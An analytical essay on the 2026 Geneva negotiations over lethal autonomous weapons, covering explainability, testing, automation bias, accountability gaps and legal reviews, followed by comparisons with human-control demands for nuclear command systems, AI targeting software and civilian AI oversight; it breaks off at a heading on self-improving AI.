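France's doubt about explainability is also reasonable in the officer's case. A soldier who works with a sniffer dog needs to know when it tires and which smells confuse it, but not how it recognises explosives. Engineers and investigators need to know more about how a system works. Italy noted that understanding how a system reaches an outcome helps people find and correct its biases.

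On 3 September the Chair told delegations that he had amended the clause to clarify what the concepts mean and require in this context (United Nations transcript of that morning). In the new version, again numbered 39(c), systems were to function in an "adequately reliable" manner. He moved "predictable" to the second part of the sentence, beside "traceable", and left out "explainable". Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the omission. The British delegation had wanted to include "explainable" and leave out "traceable".

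That afternoon the United States said it would still prefer to delete the clause despite this compromise, though it was willing to keep working on the concepts. Israel also supported deletion. Ireland asked the group to keep the concepts "in some capacity" so that later negotiators could carry them forward. By Brazil's account, the report adopted the next day no longer contained the references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Brazil complained that every earlier version had included them, but the December text had not. The transcripts do not show who insisted on the deletion, which included reliability even though no government had singled it out.

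Utrecht University had prepared for this outcome by telling delegations that the draft also covered most of the substance elsewhere: predictability in the ban on effects that people cannot anticipate, reliability in the clauses on testing and data bias, and explainability wherever the text called for people to understand a system. Traceability was the least covered elsewhere, so the university proposed adding, in the paragraph on investigations, that states should keep records such as operational logs. The Chair instead shortened that paragraph the next morning, and the British delegate noticed that the words on investigation and reporting were gone.

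The deletion therefore probably weakened traceability the most. Armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable and predictable weapons, and Ukraine called that part of the clause "ordinary common sense", but armed forces have less reason to want a complete record of their mistakes.

### Testing and training

People learn how a weapon behaves mainly by testing it and training with it. In December the group had provisionally agreed on testing with "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments, and the July draft referred to realistic and variable environments. The Chair removed "realistic" in August because delegations could not agree on what a realistic simulation is. He also explained that the group had moved towards simulations over time so that no battleground would become "a testing ground".

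Ireland, Australia and Mexico wanted the word "realistic" restored. Ireland argued that purely virtual simulations would not give a reasonable level of certainty about how a system would perform in changing situations. Mexico said that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine also considered realistic simulations pivotal, but it supported the Chair's new wording. Utrecht University was more worried about the loss of "variable", because without it a state could test a system in a narrow range of places unlike those where it would use the system. For example, a drone might recognise tanks on a dry training ground but fail to recognise them when they are covered in mud and crews have tied branches to the turrets.

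The ICRC proposed simulations that represent the expected operational environment "to the extent feasible", and Belgium, Singapore and Panama supported this. The United Kingdom doubted that simulations are always necessary, since a state may be able to establish performance by other means. On 2 September, Russia proposed shorter wording that referred to simulations "in the operational environment", and Brazil warned against any change that might suggest testing in real operations. By the following afternoon, Russia's version included "realistic simulations" in the "expected operational environments".

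Stop Killer Robots said in March that even realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave (those that always respond to the same input in the same way), and that more complex systems cannot be tested reliably this way. This probably goes too far, because engineers can run a complex system through thousands of simulated attacks and count its errors. But the error count applies only to the conditions they thought to simulate, and an enemy has good reason to create others. A test result also becomes outdated when someone changes the software, which is one reason many governments wanted new legal reviews after modifications.

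The drafts called for guidance, training and instructions for the people in the chain of command and for those who operate a system. The December text also called for interfaces that users can understand. Nobody opposed training, but there was an argument over the word "in" in the Chair's reference to people "in control of" the weapons. The Chair had used this phrase because those people are not always the same as those in the wider chain of command. Israel wanted to delete "in" so that the clause would not reopen the debate on human control.

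On 3 September the Chair made a less conspicuous but more important change, replacing a duty to ensure that people understand a system's capabilities and limitations with a duty to ensure that they *can* understand them, since understanding itself is hard to guarantee. This is realistic, but a state could meet the new duty by providing an excellent manual, even if the officer on duty has never opened it.

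### Bias in the machine and in its user

The drafts used the word "bias" for two problems, one of which is in the system itself. If engineers train a drone's software mostly on pictures of fighters from one region, the software may mistake farmers from that region for fighters because of their clothes. Stop Killer Robots prefers to call this algorithmic bias, and says that people can reduce it but not eliminate it. The campaign therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The United States wanted to limit the clause on bias to bias that makes a system more likely to attack civilians or civilian objects.

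Automation bias is a bias in the user, which Chile described as the risk that people trust too much in the information or results that automated systems produce. The United States called it a challenge for personnel and proposed moving it to the measures on responsibility, and the United Kingdom thought this proposal was helpful.

Both clauses said that states "should" act against bias, at first "as much as possible". Ukraine wanted "must", because it regards reducing bias as part of the duty to take precautions. On 3 September the Chair's draft changed the qualifier to "as feasible". Switzerland feared that this gave states too much latitude, and Norway asked why the words were needed, since "should" already made the clauses an encouragement. The American delegate acknowledged that his side had been "a cheerleader for feasible" but suggested having no qualifier. The United Kingdom agreed,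 and the Chair dropped it. This edit made the text slightly stronger, while most others that week weakened it. The United States still wanted to link both clauses to compliance with IHL.

### What experiments show about undue trust

The delegations treated automation bias as a known danger but cited no figures. Psychologists have measured it for decades. In an experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students watch instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, although the instruments showed that it was wrong.

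*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, describes an experiment that comes closer to a military decision. More than 500 people, none chosen for military experience, took part in simulated drone missions. They briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

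Trained professionals do better, but they can still be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor received six written cases and advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors were free to ignore the advice, but they scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

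None of these people was an officer with months of practice on one system, and Holbrook's participants could not look at the image again, whereas a drone crew often can. The percentages therefore do not apply to a command post. But the errors were in the same direction in all three experiments, and the doctors' results suggest that the training called for in the drafts would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

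This is a difficulty for positions that rely on a person's approval. Belgium wanted the operator to authorise any substantial change to a mission. If a drone under fire proposes a new search area and the operator has ten seconds to accept or refuse, she is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants and will probably accept. Ireland demanded that people keep the power to intervene, but an operator who waits for the system to warn her about civilians may make the other kind of error and miss those it fails to detect.

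In 2018 the United States objected to "control" as a standard because a person could approve strikes by reflex. The American standard of human judgement has the same weakness. A commander could also approve a launch by reflex if software has proposed the target area and displayed a reassuring estimate of civilian deaths. The approval would look like human judgement in the records, even if the commander had never questioned the estimate.

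Once someone has set limits on area, duration and number of engagements, those limits are less vulnerable to an operator's excessive trust in the system. A drone that must stop after forty minutes will stop however much its operator trusts it, provided the mechanism works. Several of the governments that put most weight on human judgement, including the United States and Israel, were also reluctant to make the text's control measures mandatory. They would therefore depend more heavily on the person who approves the attack.

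## Who is accountable, and whether control is a legal duty

If an officer approves a drone strike on a rocket launcher and the drone destroys a school bus instead, several parties might be held accountable: the officer, the general who set her mission, the lawyers who cleared the drone for use, the company that trained its software, or the state that owns the drone. The drafts dealt with most of these, but governments disagreed about how firm the duties should be and whether controlling the weapon is a legal duty.

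### Five ways to hold someone to account

| Mechanism | What it could establish about the bus | Term that relies on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | Who ordered the attack and who set its limits | Appropriate human judgement (United States) |
| Individual criminal responsibility | Whether anyone committed a war crime | Meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots and others) |
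| Legal review of new weapons | Whether the drone should have been in service | Human involvement (United Kingdom) |
| State responsibility | Whether the state owes reparation | Human control in forms each state chooses (Russia) |
| Investigation and reporting | What happened and who may be at fault | All of them |

No government ranked these mechanisms, but each term for the human role fits some of them better than others. The American standard concerns a person's decision to use force, so applying it requires a commander with the authority to decide. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, the United States described a responsible chain of command as the mechanism through which armed forces implement the rules on attacks. "Human involvement" includes lawyers who work years before an attack, and a legal review records their conclusions. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement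 on Box V* (2026) treats meaningful human control as a precondition for meaningful responsibility and accountability.

Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, which makes the state the main party that others can hold to account. It also rejects outside rules on how a state investigates its own conduct. At the United Nations session on 2 September, it asked the Chair to delete the clause on investigations, calling it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs.

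That clause required states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents in which the use of a system may have broken the law. Pakistan saw no interference in this, because the word "internal" let each state decide what form the mechanisms would take. It also said that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The United States and India objected instead that the clause turned a good practice into an obligation, though India accepted the principle. Pakistan has the better case on the worst incidents, because the Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige every party to search for people accused of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected civilians, and to try them or hand them over. The objection is stronger for lesser incidents, for which those treaties prescribe no standing procedure. The next day,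 the Chair removed the words on investigation and reporting from the draft.

A chain of command runs from the general through other officers to the soldier at the screen, and each person in it has authority over the next. The chain is most useful for identifying who is accountable when the fault lies in an order, for example if the general included a school route in the search area, and helps less if every order was reasonable and the drone misread its sensors. In the draft of 3 September, the list of control measures no longer described this chain as human, although the clause on accountability did. Nottingham University asked for the word "human" to be restored, according to the United Nations transcript. The omission is odd, because the United States had proposed the words "human command and control" two days earlier.

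### What the ban on transfer leaves open

States have agreed since 2019 that accountability cannot pass to a machine, so neither an officer nor a state can escape it by blaming the weapon. In the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the parties also agreed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that involve lethal autonomous weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

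The principle rules out holding the machine accountable but does not specify which person is accountable. Bangladesh said on 2 September that humans bear criminal responsibility for grave violations, but that commanders, programmers, operators and manufacturers are not automatically liable. Chile warned against reading the clause as responsibility without fault, and did not want autonomy to shift responsibility from states to individuals. IHLYI, an observer organisation, asked the group to consider how states could oversee software developers and data providers, but did not ask for new duties on companies. If the drone mistook the bus because a contractor had labelled its training pictures carelessly, the principle does not establish whether the families should hold the contractor, the officer or the ministry accountable.

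It is also unclear whether people answer only for their decisions or also for the consequences. The August draft made states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible for their "decisions" about these weapons, and a further sentence extended this across the weapon's life cycle. Pakistan read that sentence as also covering the consequences of decisions, and valued it for that reason. The United States found the sentence unclear and asked the Chair to delete it. It also wanted the clause to say that "accountability", not "responsibility", cannot be transferred, as the 2019 guiding principle does. Responsibility is a duty a person has while deciding, and accountability means having to answer afterwards. But the choice between decisions and consequences matters more to victims' families, because even a careful decision can kill people.

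### When a machine errs and nobody is guilty

Panama argued on 1 September that states need the concept of human control to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation led to a war crime. Sri Lanka explained the difficulty by pointing out that liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge. Applied to the bus, the argument runs as follows:

1. To convict someone of attacking civilians, a court normally has to find that he meant to attack them.
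2. The officer meant to attack a rocket launcher. She did not choose the bus or know that it was there.
3. Her general knew no more about the bus than she did, and the engineers had never heard of the valley.
4. The drone did select the bus, but it has no intentions in the legal sense and no court can punish it.
5. The children are therefore dead, and nobody has committed a war crime.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a moral version of this argument in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice they could neither predict nor control, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. He thought a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

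The argument holds for genuine accidents, but it also holds for many that don't involve autonomous weapons. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, having mistaken it for another building, and killed 42 people. The US military found that its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. Autonomy could make such cases more common. If a drone rather than a gunner selects a bus as a target, there may be nobody on the attacking side who saw the bus and can tell a court what they saw.

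Whether the officer can be convicted also depends on what she knew. Suppose tests had shown that the drone often mistakes buses for launchers in fog, and she launched it beside a school in fog. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court normally requires that the accused meant the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events, so knowing of a one-in-five risk would probably not be enough there. In both courts, a prosecutor would want the test results and evidence that she had read them. An officer who never read the manual may therefore be harder to convict than one who studied it, which is a good reason to require officers to know how their weapons perform.

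Türkiye accepted that individual criminal responsibility is well established, but called its application unsettled where a system selects and engages a target without human intervention. It therefore wanted the text to say that states "should", not "must", ensure individual accountability. Norway drew the opposite conclusion, because it saw the clause's whole purpose as avoiding a gap in accountability as machines take over human tasks. Canada was concerned that the wording could be read as requiring states to guarantee a particular outcome, and proposed that they "must take measures to ensure" accountability. Canada's wording seems the best of the three because it keeps the obligation without requiring states to guarantee an outcome, which no state could do.

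The Chair told Türkiye that the draft included traceability, predictability and reliability because individual accountability was difficult to establish. The group deleted all three before adopting the report.

### What states and commanders still answer for

The usual reply to the accountability gap is that states remain responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. State responsibility does not generally require a guilty mind. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and the launch is the officer's act whether or not she chose the bus as the target. The families' government could therefore demand reparation without proving that anyone meant to kill the children.

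It would still have to show that the attack broke a rule. If the officer took every feasible precaution and the drone failed in a way nobody could have expected, there may be no breach and no legal duty to pay. Getting a state to admit a breach is also hard. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. The navy punished none of the crew.

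Commanders have their own duty to take precautions, and military law can punish carelessness that falls well short of a war crime, as the measures after Kunduz show. International law also makes a superior guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and did not try to stop the crimes or punish the subordinates. This rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A general could still be guilty under it if he let his officers use drones criminally.

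Together, these duties close much of the gap. If the officer was careless, her army can punish her, and if the state broke the law, it owes reparation. If nobody was at fault, justice does not require a conviction. A fund that compensated victims without proof of fault would help more in that case, though no delegation proposed one in the debate on 2 September.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when many people are each slightly at fault. For example, testers might end the trials a week early, the manual might not mention fog, a general might draw the search area too wide, and an officer might trust her screen. Bangladesh warned of this kind of outcome, in which responsibility becomes "increasingly diffused". The law of state responsibility handles it better than criminal law does, because all these people may have been acting for the same state. But Bangladesh also argued that deterrence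 depends on finding the individuals responsible for the gravest violations. Compensation paid by the state years later is unlikely to do much to deter other generals.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

A legal review can prevent deaths instead of assigning blame for them afterwards. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Chair's August suggestions followed this wording closely and said that states "must" carry out such reviews in accordance with their obligations.

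Türkiye is not a party to the protocol and did not want language from it in a text for all states. The United States and Israel also opposed "must", and the United States proposed using the 2019 guiding principle on reviews instead. Sweden pointed out that this principle also contains "must". Norway refused to weaken the verb because it is legally bound to review weapons, and noted that the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "their obligations" already protected states outside the protocol. Norway was right about the qualifiers, because requiring states to meet their own obligations places no new duty on a state that has none.

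Software makes legal reviews harder because it can change after the lawyers have finished. A drone approved in January may receive an update in June that lets it recognise new kinds of target. The draft required a further review for changes with a "substantial impact" on identification, selection and engagement or on the anticipated effects. New Zealand objected that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial. The United States proposed that states should review changes that "could" make all use unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which use is lawful. Brazil and Norway were interested in this proposal. The American test is closer to the question a lawyer has to answer, and "could" lets a review begin before anyone knows whether the change has either effect. Russia wanted no separate provision on changes because it thought the ordinary review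 procedure already covered them.

A related clause in the August draft stated that countries "shall" not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems incapable of lawful use. Russia said the clause contradicted the one on reviews, since a proper review would already have stopped such a weapon. Norway replied that the two clauses worked together: if a review finds that nobody could use a weapon lawfully, the state must not manufacture it. Russia's argument assumes that every state conducts reviews and obeys the results. France, Sweden and South Korea raised a more practical objection, that states might need small numbers of such weapons to develop countermeasures. India and Israel argued that IHL, or the convention itself, deals mainly with use. The Chair dropped the clause on 3 September. Cuba, New Zealand, Chile and Germany regretted this, and Germany put on record that it still regards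 the subject as part of any future negotiation.

### A means of obeying the law or a duty of its own

Australia told the group on 1 September that control and human judgement are a means of complying with international humanitarian law (IHL), not a distinct legal obligation. Israel likewise said that they are not a standalone rule. Türkiye took the same view before the report's adoption. Denmark agreed that IHL has no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but thought that compliance always requires some form of human involvement.

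If control is only a means of complying with the law, a commander who sets no time limit on a drone may have done nothing wrong, provided he took the precautions the law requires. He is like a driver whose only duty is to drive carefully, and people may argue afterwards about whether he did. If a time limit is a duty of its own, the commander is in breach as soon as he launches the drone without one, just as a driver who does 50 where the limit is 30 breaks the law even on an empty road. Nobody has to wait for a civilian to be killed or inquire into the commander's state of mind, so binding measures would also narrow the accountability gap.

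Australia and Israel are right that no existing treaty contains a general rule that people must control their weapons. The ICRC partly accepts this, since it derives control over effects from existing rules rather than treating it as a new standard. But the lack of such a rule is no argument against writing one. On 2 September, the ICRC cited the CCW's own rules on mines as a precedent. One article of Amended Protocol II restates general principles, and the next four add specific restrictions for mines and booby traps. Ireland called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling". South Korea agreed, but did not want negotiators to go beyond existing law in every paragraph.

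The opponents also had a procedural argument. The group's mandate was to formulate elements without prejudging the nature of an instrument, and the Chair said the group was not creating a legally binding one. The measures therefore could not bind anyone yet, whatever verb introduced them. Governments argued about the verbs mainly because later negotiators would start from this text.

### A menu or a minimum

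States disagreed most sharply over the list of measures for exercising control, such as limits on targets and duration and the ability to switch a system off. Pakistan feared that the list could become a "menu" from which states choose what is convenient.

| Status of the listed measures, 1 September 2026 | Who supported it |
|---|---|
| Required, though the list need not be complete | Belgium, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, the ICRC |
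| Deliberately left open | Norway, with Pakistan as a fallback |
| Dependent on circumstances | Australia, Canada |
| Examples of possible measures | Israel, Finland |
| Three always necessary, others where feasible | United States |

Sri Lanka wanted the core parameters of human control to be mandatory baselines. Bangladesh objected to expressions such as "include inter alia" and "can limit", which in its view turned safeguards into options. Canada did not consider the listed measures to be existing or cumulative obligations, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Israel proposed introducing the list with "can include, where appropriate", which would have made every listed measure optional.

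The Chair's August wording described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called quite clever. Pakistan preferred an obligation but could accept this wording. Its delegate said, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

The United States rejects "control" as a legal standard, but it regards three measures as always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of effects, and limits on civilian harm. In the American view, then, existing law already requires a minimum human role.

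This minimum and the ICRC's both include a chain of command, some human assessment and limits on effects. The ICRC also requires that a person authorise substantial changes to the mission and that people can deactivate the system in time. The United States found the rule on changes problematic and wanted deactivation only where feasible. It also treated limits on area and duration as ways of reducing harm, not as separate requirements. A commander who let a drone search a whole province for a week could therefore meet the American minimum if he had assessed the effects and limited the harm in some other way. The ICRC would expect him to be able to restrict the area and the time, although it does not propose a maximum for either.

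On 3 September, Stop Killer Robots said it was deeply concerned that the revised draft could make the measures look like an "optional menu", and it suspected that some governments intended this.

### Türkiye and the word "must"

Russia, the United States, Türkiye, Israel and China wanted to replace "must" with "should" in at least some places. China argued that the Geneva Conventions mostly use words like "must" for specific situations, not to define a state's general responsibilities, and that an instrument does not necessarily lose authority without them. One counterexample is the duty to search for and try people accused of grave breaches, a general responsibility that the conventions express as an obligation on every party. Ireland did not expect agreement on the verbs that week and wanted to leave them to future negotiations.

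Türkiye proposed a more general solution on 2 September, a clause stating that the elements do not themselves create, alter or expand states' rights and obligations. The Chair was reluctant to add such a clause on top of weakening individual verbs, and compared doing both to wearing braces and a belt.

Türkiye then made the same point in an explanation of position, which it read out on 4 September, a few hours before the report's adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. It understood "must" in the text to reflect existing obligations and to apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. It added that its acceptance did not mean it recognised these formulations as settled customary law.

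The point about customary law matters most because customary rules arise from what states do and what they accept as law. If a government joins a consensus on the word "must", others may later cite this as evidence that it accepted a duty. Türkiye's statement makes it harder to use the consensus this way against Türkiye. It does not change what the text means for Norway or Brazil, or stop a court from finding, on other evidence, that a customary rule exists.

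Türkiye's list of paragraphs containing "must" included the one on legal reviews, so the attempt to replace the verb there had not succeeded by the last hours of the talks. The list also included paragraphs 41 and 42, which are at about the point where earlier drafts had the clauses on responsibility, so "must" had probably remained in those clauses too.

### What the adopted text settled

By adopting the clause on control and human judgement, states agreed that lawful use requires both. The report also includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the Chair's summary in the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. But states have not agreed that failing to exercise control breaks a separate rule, and Türkiye has put on record that it does not read the text as creating one.

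Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations, but called the common understanding on core elements no minor feat and wanted to negotiate on that basis. Human Rights Watch listed among the losses the references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to the properties that make a system understandable. Removing the references to design and development leaves less in the text about the engineers and testers whose mistakes may have led to the attack on the bus. Removing the reference to ethics affects accountability less. Canada, which had wanted to move that reference to another clause or delete it, noted that IHL does not oblige anyone to consider ethics when operating weapons.

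Human Rights Watch also says that states narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL alone. That seems too pessimistic about the clause on control and human judgement, which, by the Chair's account, refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict". When the United States proposed similar wording on 1 September, Australia said it would include the law of state responsibility, and Norway thought it would cover human rights law where that applies in war. Israel was willing to consider the phrase but preferred a reference to IHL only. The families of the children on the bus could therefore use the text to support a claim against the state, but the state's lawyers could cite Israel's narrower reading against them.

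## The same demand for nuclear weapons, targeting advice and general AI

Outside the Geneva talks, governments have also demanded human control or oversight of AI in nuclear arsenals, in military uses more broadly and in general. They use nearly the same words in each case but ask for different things. For example, many delegations in Geneva accept that an officer has enough control over a drone if he restricts it to one valley for forty minutes, but almost nobody would accept a president setting the conditions for a nuclear launch hours in advance and leaving the rest to a computer.

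### A human decision for each nuclear launch

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point.

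The Lima statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information on which leaders base it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and told his superiors so. If software had done his job and passed the alarm on as confirmed, the Soviet leader would still have decided personally whether to fire, which is all the statement requires, but he would have had to decide within minutes, based on false information.

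France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the General Assembly on behalf of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, repeats a broader commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers Petrov's job, and "executing" covers the crews who carry out the order.

The United States thus accepts the term "human control" for nuclear weapons, although it told the Geneva group that it had never agreed on that terminology for autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a human decision is much easier to require in the nuclear case. A president may never have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, whereas a ship's crew may have to respond within seconds, many times in one day.

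The idea of indirect control, which most delegations in Geneva accept, is also much harder to apply to nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the general staff, a few officers in a bunker would decide whether to launch. If Perimeter had launched the missiles itself, humans would hardly have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, because sensor readings would have triggered the launch. Yet the leaders would arguably have had indirect control, since they had chosen the launch conditions and when to activate the system.

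### The General Assembly's resolution and the nuclear powers

In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on the subject to the UN General Assembly. It had consulted other governments since July and told the Assembly's disarmament committee that its draft would create no new process and have no budgetary implications, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). On 1 December the Assembly adopted the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states have eliminated the weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

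The demand therefore applies to whole systems, whereas the Lima statement applies to one decision. These systems include satellites, radars and communication links, and much of this equipment has run automatically for decades. Nobody checks every radar echo by hand, so human control over such a system cannot mean that a person acts at every step. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not take account of the specifics of ensuring human control in the nuclear field (transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)).

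The request for national policies is more precise, but the phrase "initiate decisions" is ambiguous. A computer that warns a president of an attack arguably initiates a decision, even though the president makes it. The Assembly presumably meant that a machine must not order a launch. It was also concerned about decisions that people make with a machine's help, and warned in the preamble that AI could shorten the time for a response and produce misleading information.

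The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported the text. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, summarises the reasons Russia, China and Pakistan gave. The other governments in this table explained their positions in the committee.

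| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the Western reason |
| India | Abstained | States do not share an understanding of the concepts, AI could improve command systems, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
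| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences between nuclear states' practices |
| Japan (no nuclear weapons) | Abstained | The text had to balance risks and opportunities |

None of these reasons is an argument for letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. India said in the same statement that humans would decide whether to use them.

The Western complaint is partly right. The preamble mentions that AI could help with disarmament, for instance in verification, but not that it could improve command systems, where better software might have recognised the false alarm of 1983. Switzerland also thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but it voted in favour. The omission is a weak reason to vote against a demand that all three governments say they already meet. It looks particularly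 weak because India and Japan had similar concerns and only abstained.

The verb "demands" and the request to publish doctrine probably mattered more. RSIS thinks the nuclear states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create, and notes that they rarely disclose anything about their command systems. This is an inference, but it fits what Russia, the United States and Israel later did in Geneva, when they tried to replace "must" with "should" in another non-binding text.

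Mexico had softened its draft to win more support. Egypt voted for it but regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear states still had not supported it. Iran, another supporter, praised the resolution for stressing the need for "meaningful human control" over nuclear decisions, though the resolution does not contain that phrase. The Assembly also put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

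### Software that recommends targets

Armed forces also use AI to help choose targets for ordinary weapons. The software compares satellite images, intercepted calls and other data, and gives an officer a list of buildings or vehicles to attack, but it does not fire the weapons. The Geneva definition covers only systems that can engage targets by themselves, so it excludes this software, however strongly the software influences the officer's choice.

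The American strikes on Iran in 2026 made the use of AI for targeting advice widely known. In March the Washington Post, citing people familiar with the system, reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System, equipped with Anthropic's AI model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets to the US military, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces hit about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

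A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that does not show how long anyone spent on each, because many officers work in parallel and staff may have examined some targets weeks earlier. Cooper's assurance also does not show how carefully people decided. Suppose the 140th building on a list is a former barracks that now houses a school, and the software has relied on an old map. An officer who trusts the list and approves the target without checking has still made the final decision, but someone has to look at a recent picture to protect the pupils.

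The legal duty to take precautions applies whatever software an officer uses. But the measures that states negotiated in Geneva, such as limits on area and duration, cover a drone that hunts radars over an empty desert for twenty minutes and not software that helps to select hundreds of buildings in cities, because an officer approves each strike.

The boundary is also easy to cross. If engineers connect the software to armed drones and add a mode in which it approves its own recommendations, the combination would meet the definition as the Geneva Chair reads it, even if officers never used that mode. An army that wants to stay outside the definition can leave the mode out and have one person click to approve the recommendations.

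The General Assembly discusses software that gives targeting advice, if at all, as part of AI in the military domain. In the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, states called for "complementarity" between the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the wider discussion of military AI. That wider discussion could cover targeting advice, because the preamble of the nuclear resolution lists "systems that support military operations" among the uses of military AI. But the phrase could also describe a program that schedules lorry repairs, and the Assembly did not require human approval for the systems it covers.

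The 2025 resolution on military AI did not go much further. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), it urges states to address the technology's opportunities and challenges and provides for a three-day exchange of views in 2026. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against it.

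The United States said in its *Explanation of vote* that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would start a global regime of centralised control over AI and over American forces. It objected to UN control rather than human control, and pointed out that the American military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. The statement did not discuss targeting software or how an officer should check its advice. The American policy concerns weapons, so it does not answer the question about lists of targets either.

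The ICRC has been more specific than the Assembly. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, it asked states to ensure that such tools support human decisions and do not replace them.

### Oversight of civilian AI

On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted without a vote its first resolution on AI in general. The United States proposed it and China co-sponsored it. The resolution applies only to non-military systems. It encourages human oversight of automated decisions that affect users, for example through review of the decision, the option to have a person decide instead, or effective redress.

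Here oversight can come after the decision. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, she can ask an employee to review her application. Nobody needs to watch the software as it works or be able to stop it within seconds, because the bank can reverse a wrong refusal the following week. Delegates in Geneva argued so much about what people must do before a military strike because an army cannot undo one.

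World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. It commits governments to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems in compliance with international law, but does not specify what the overseer does. The phrase could describe the bank employee, a regulator who inspects the bank once a year, or an engineer who monitors a model during training, so governments that disagree about all three could adopt it together.

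### The British call for control of self-improving AI

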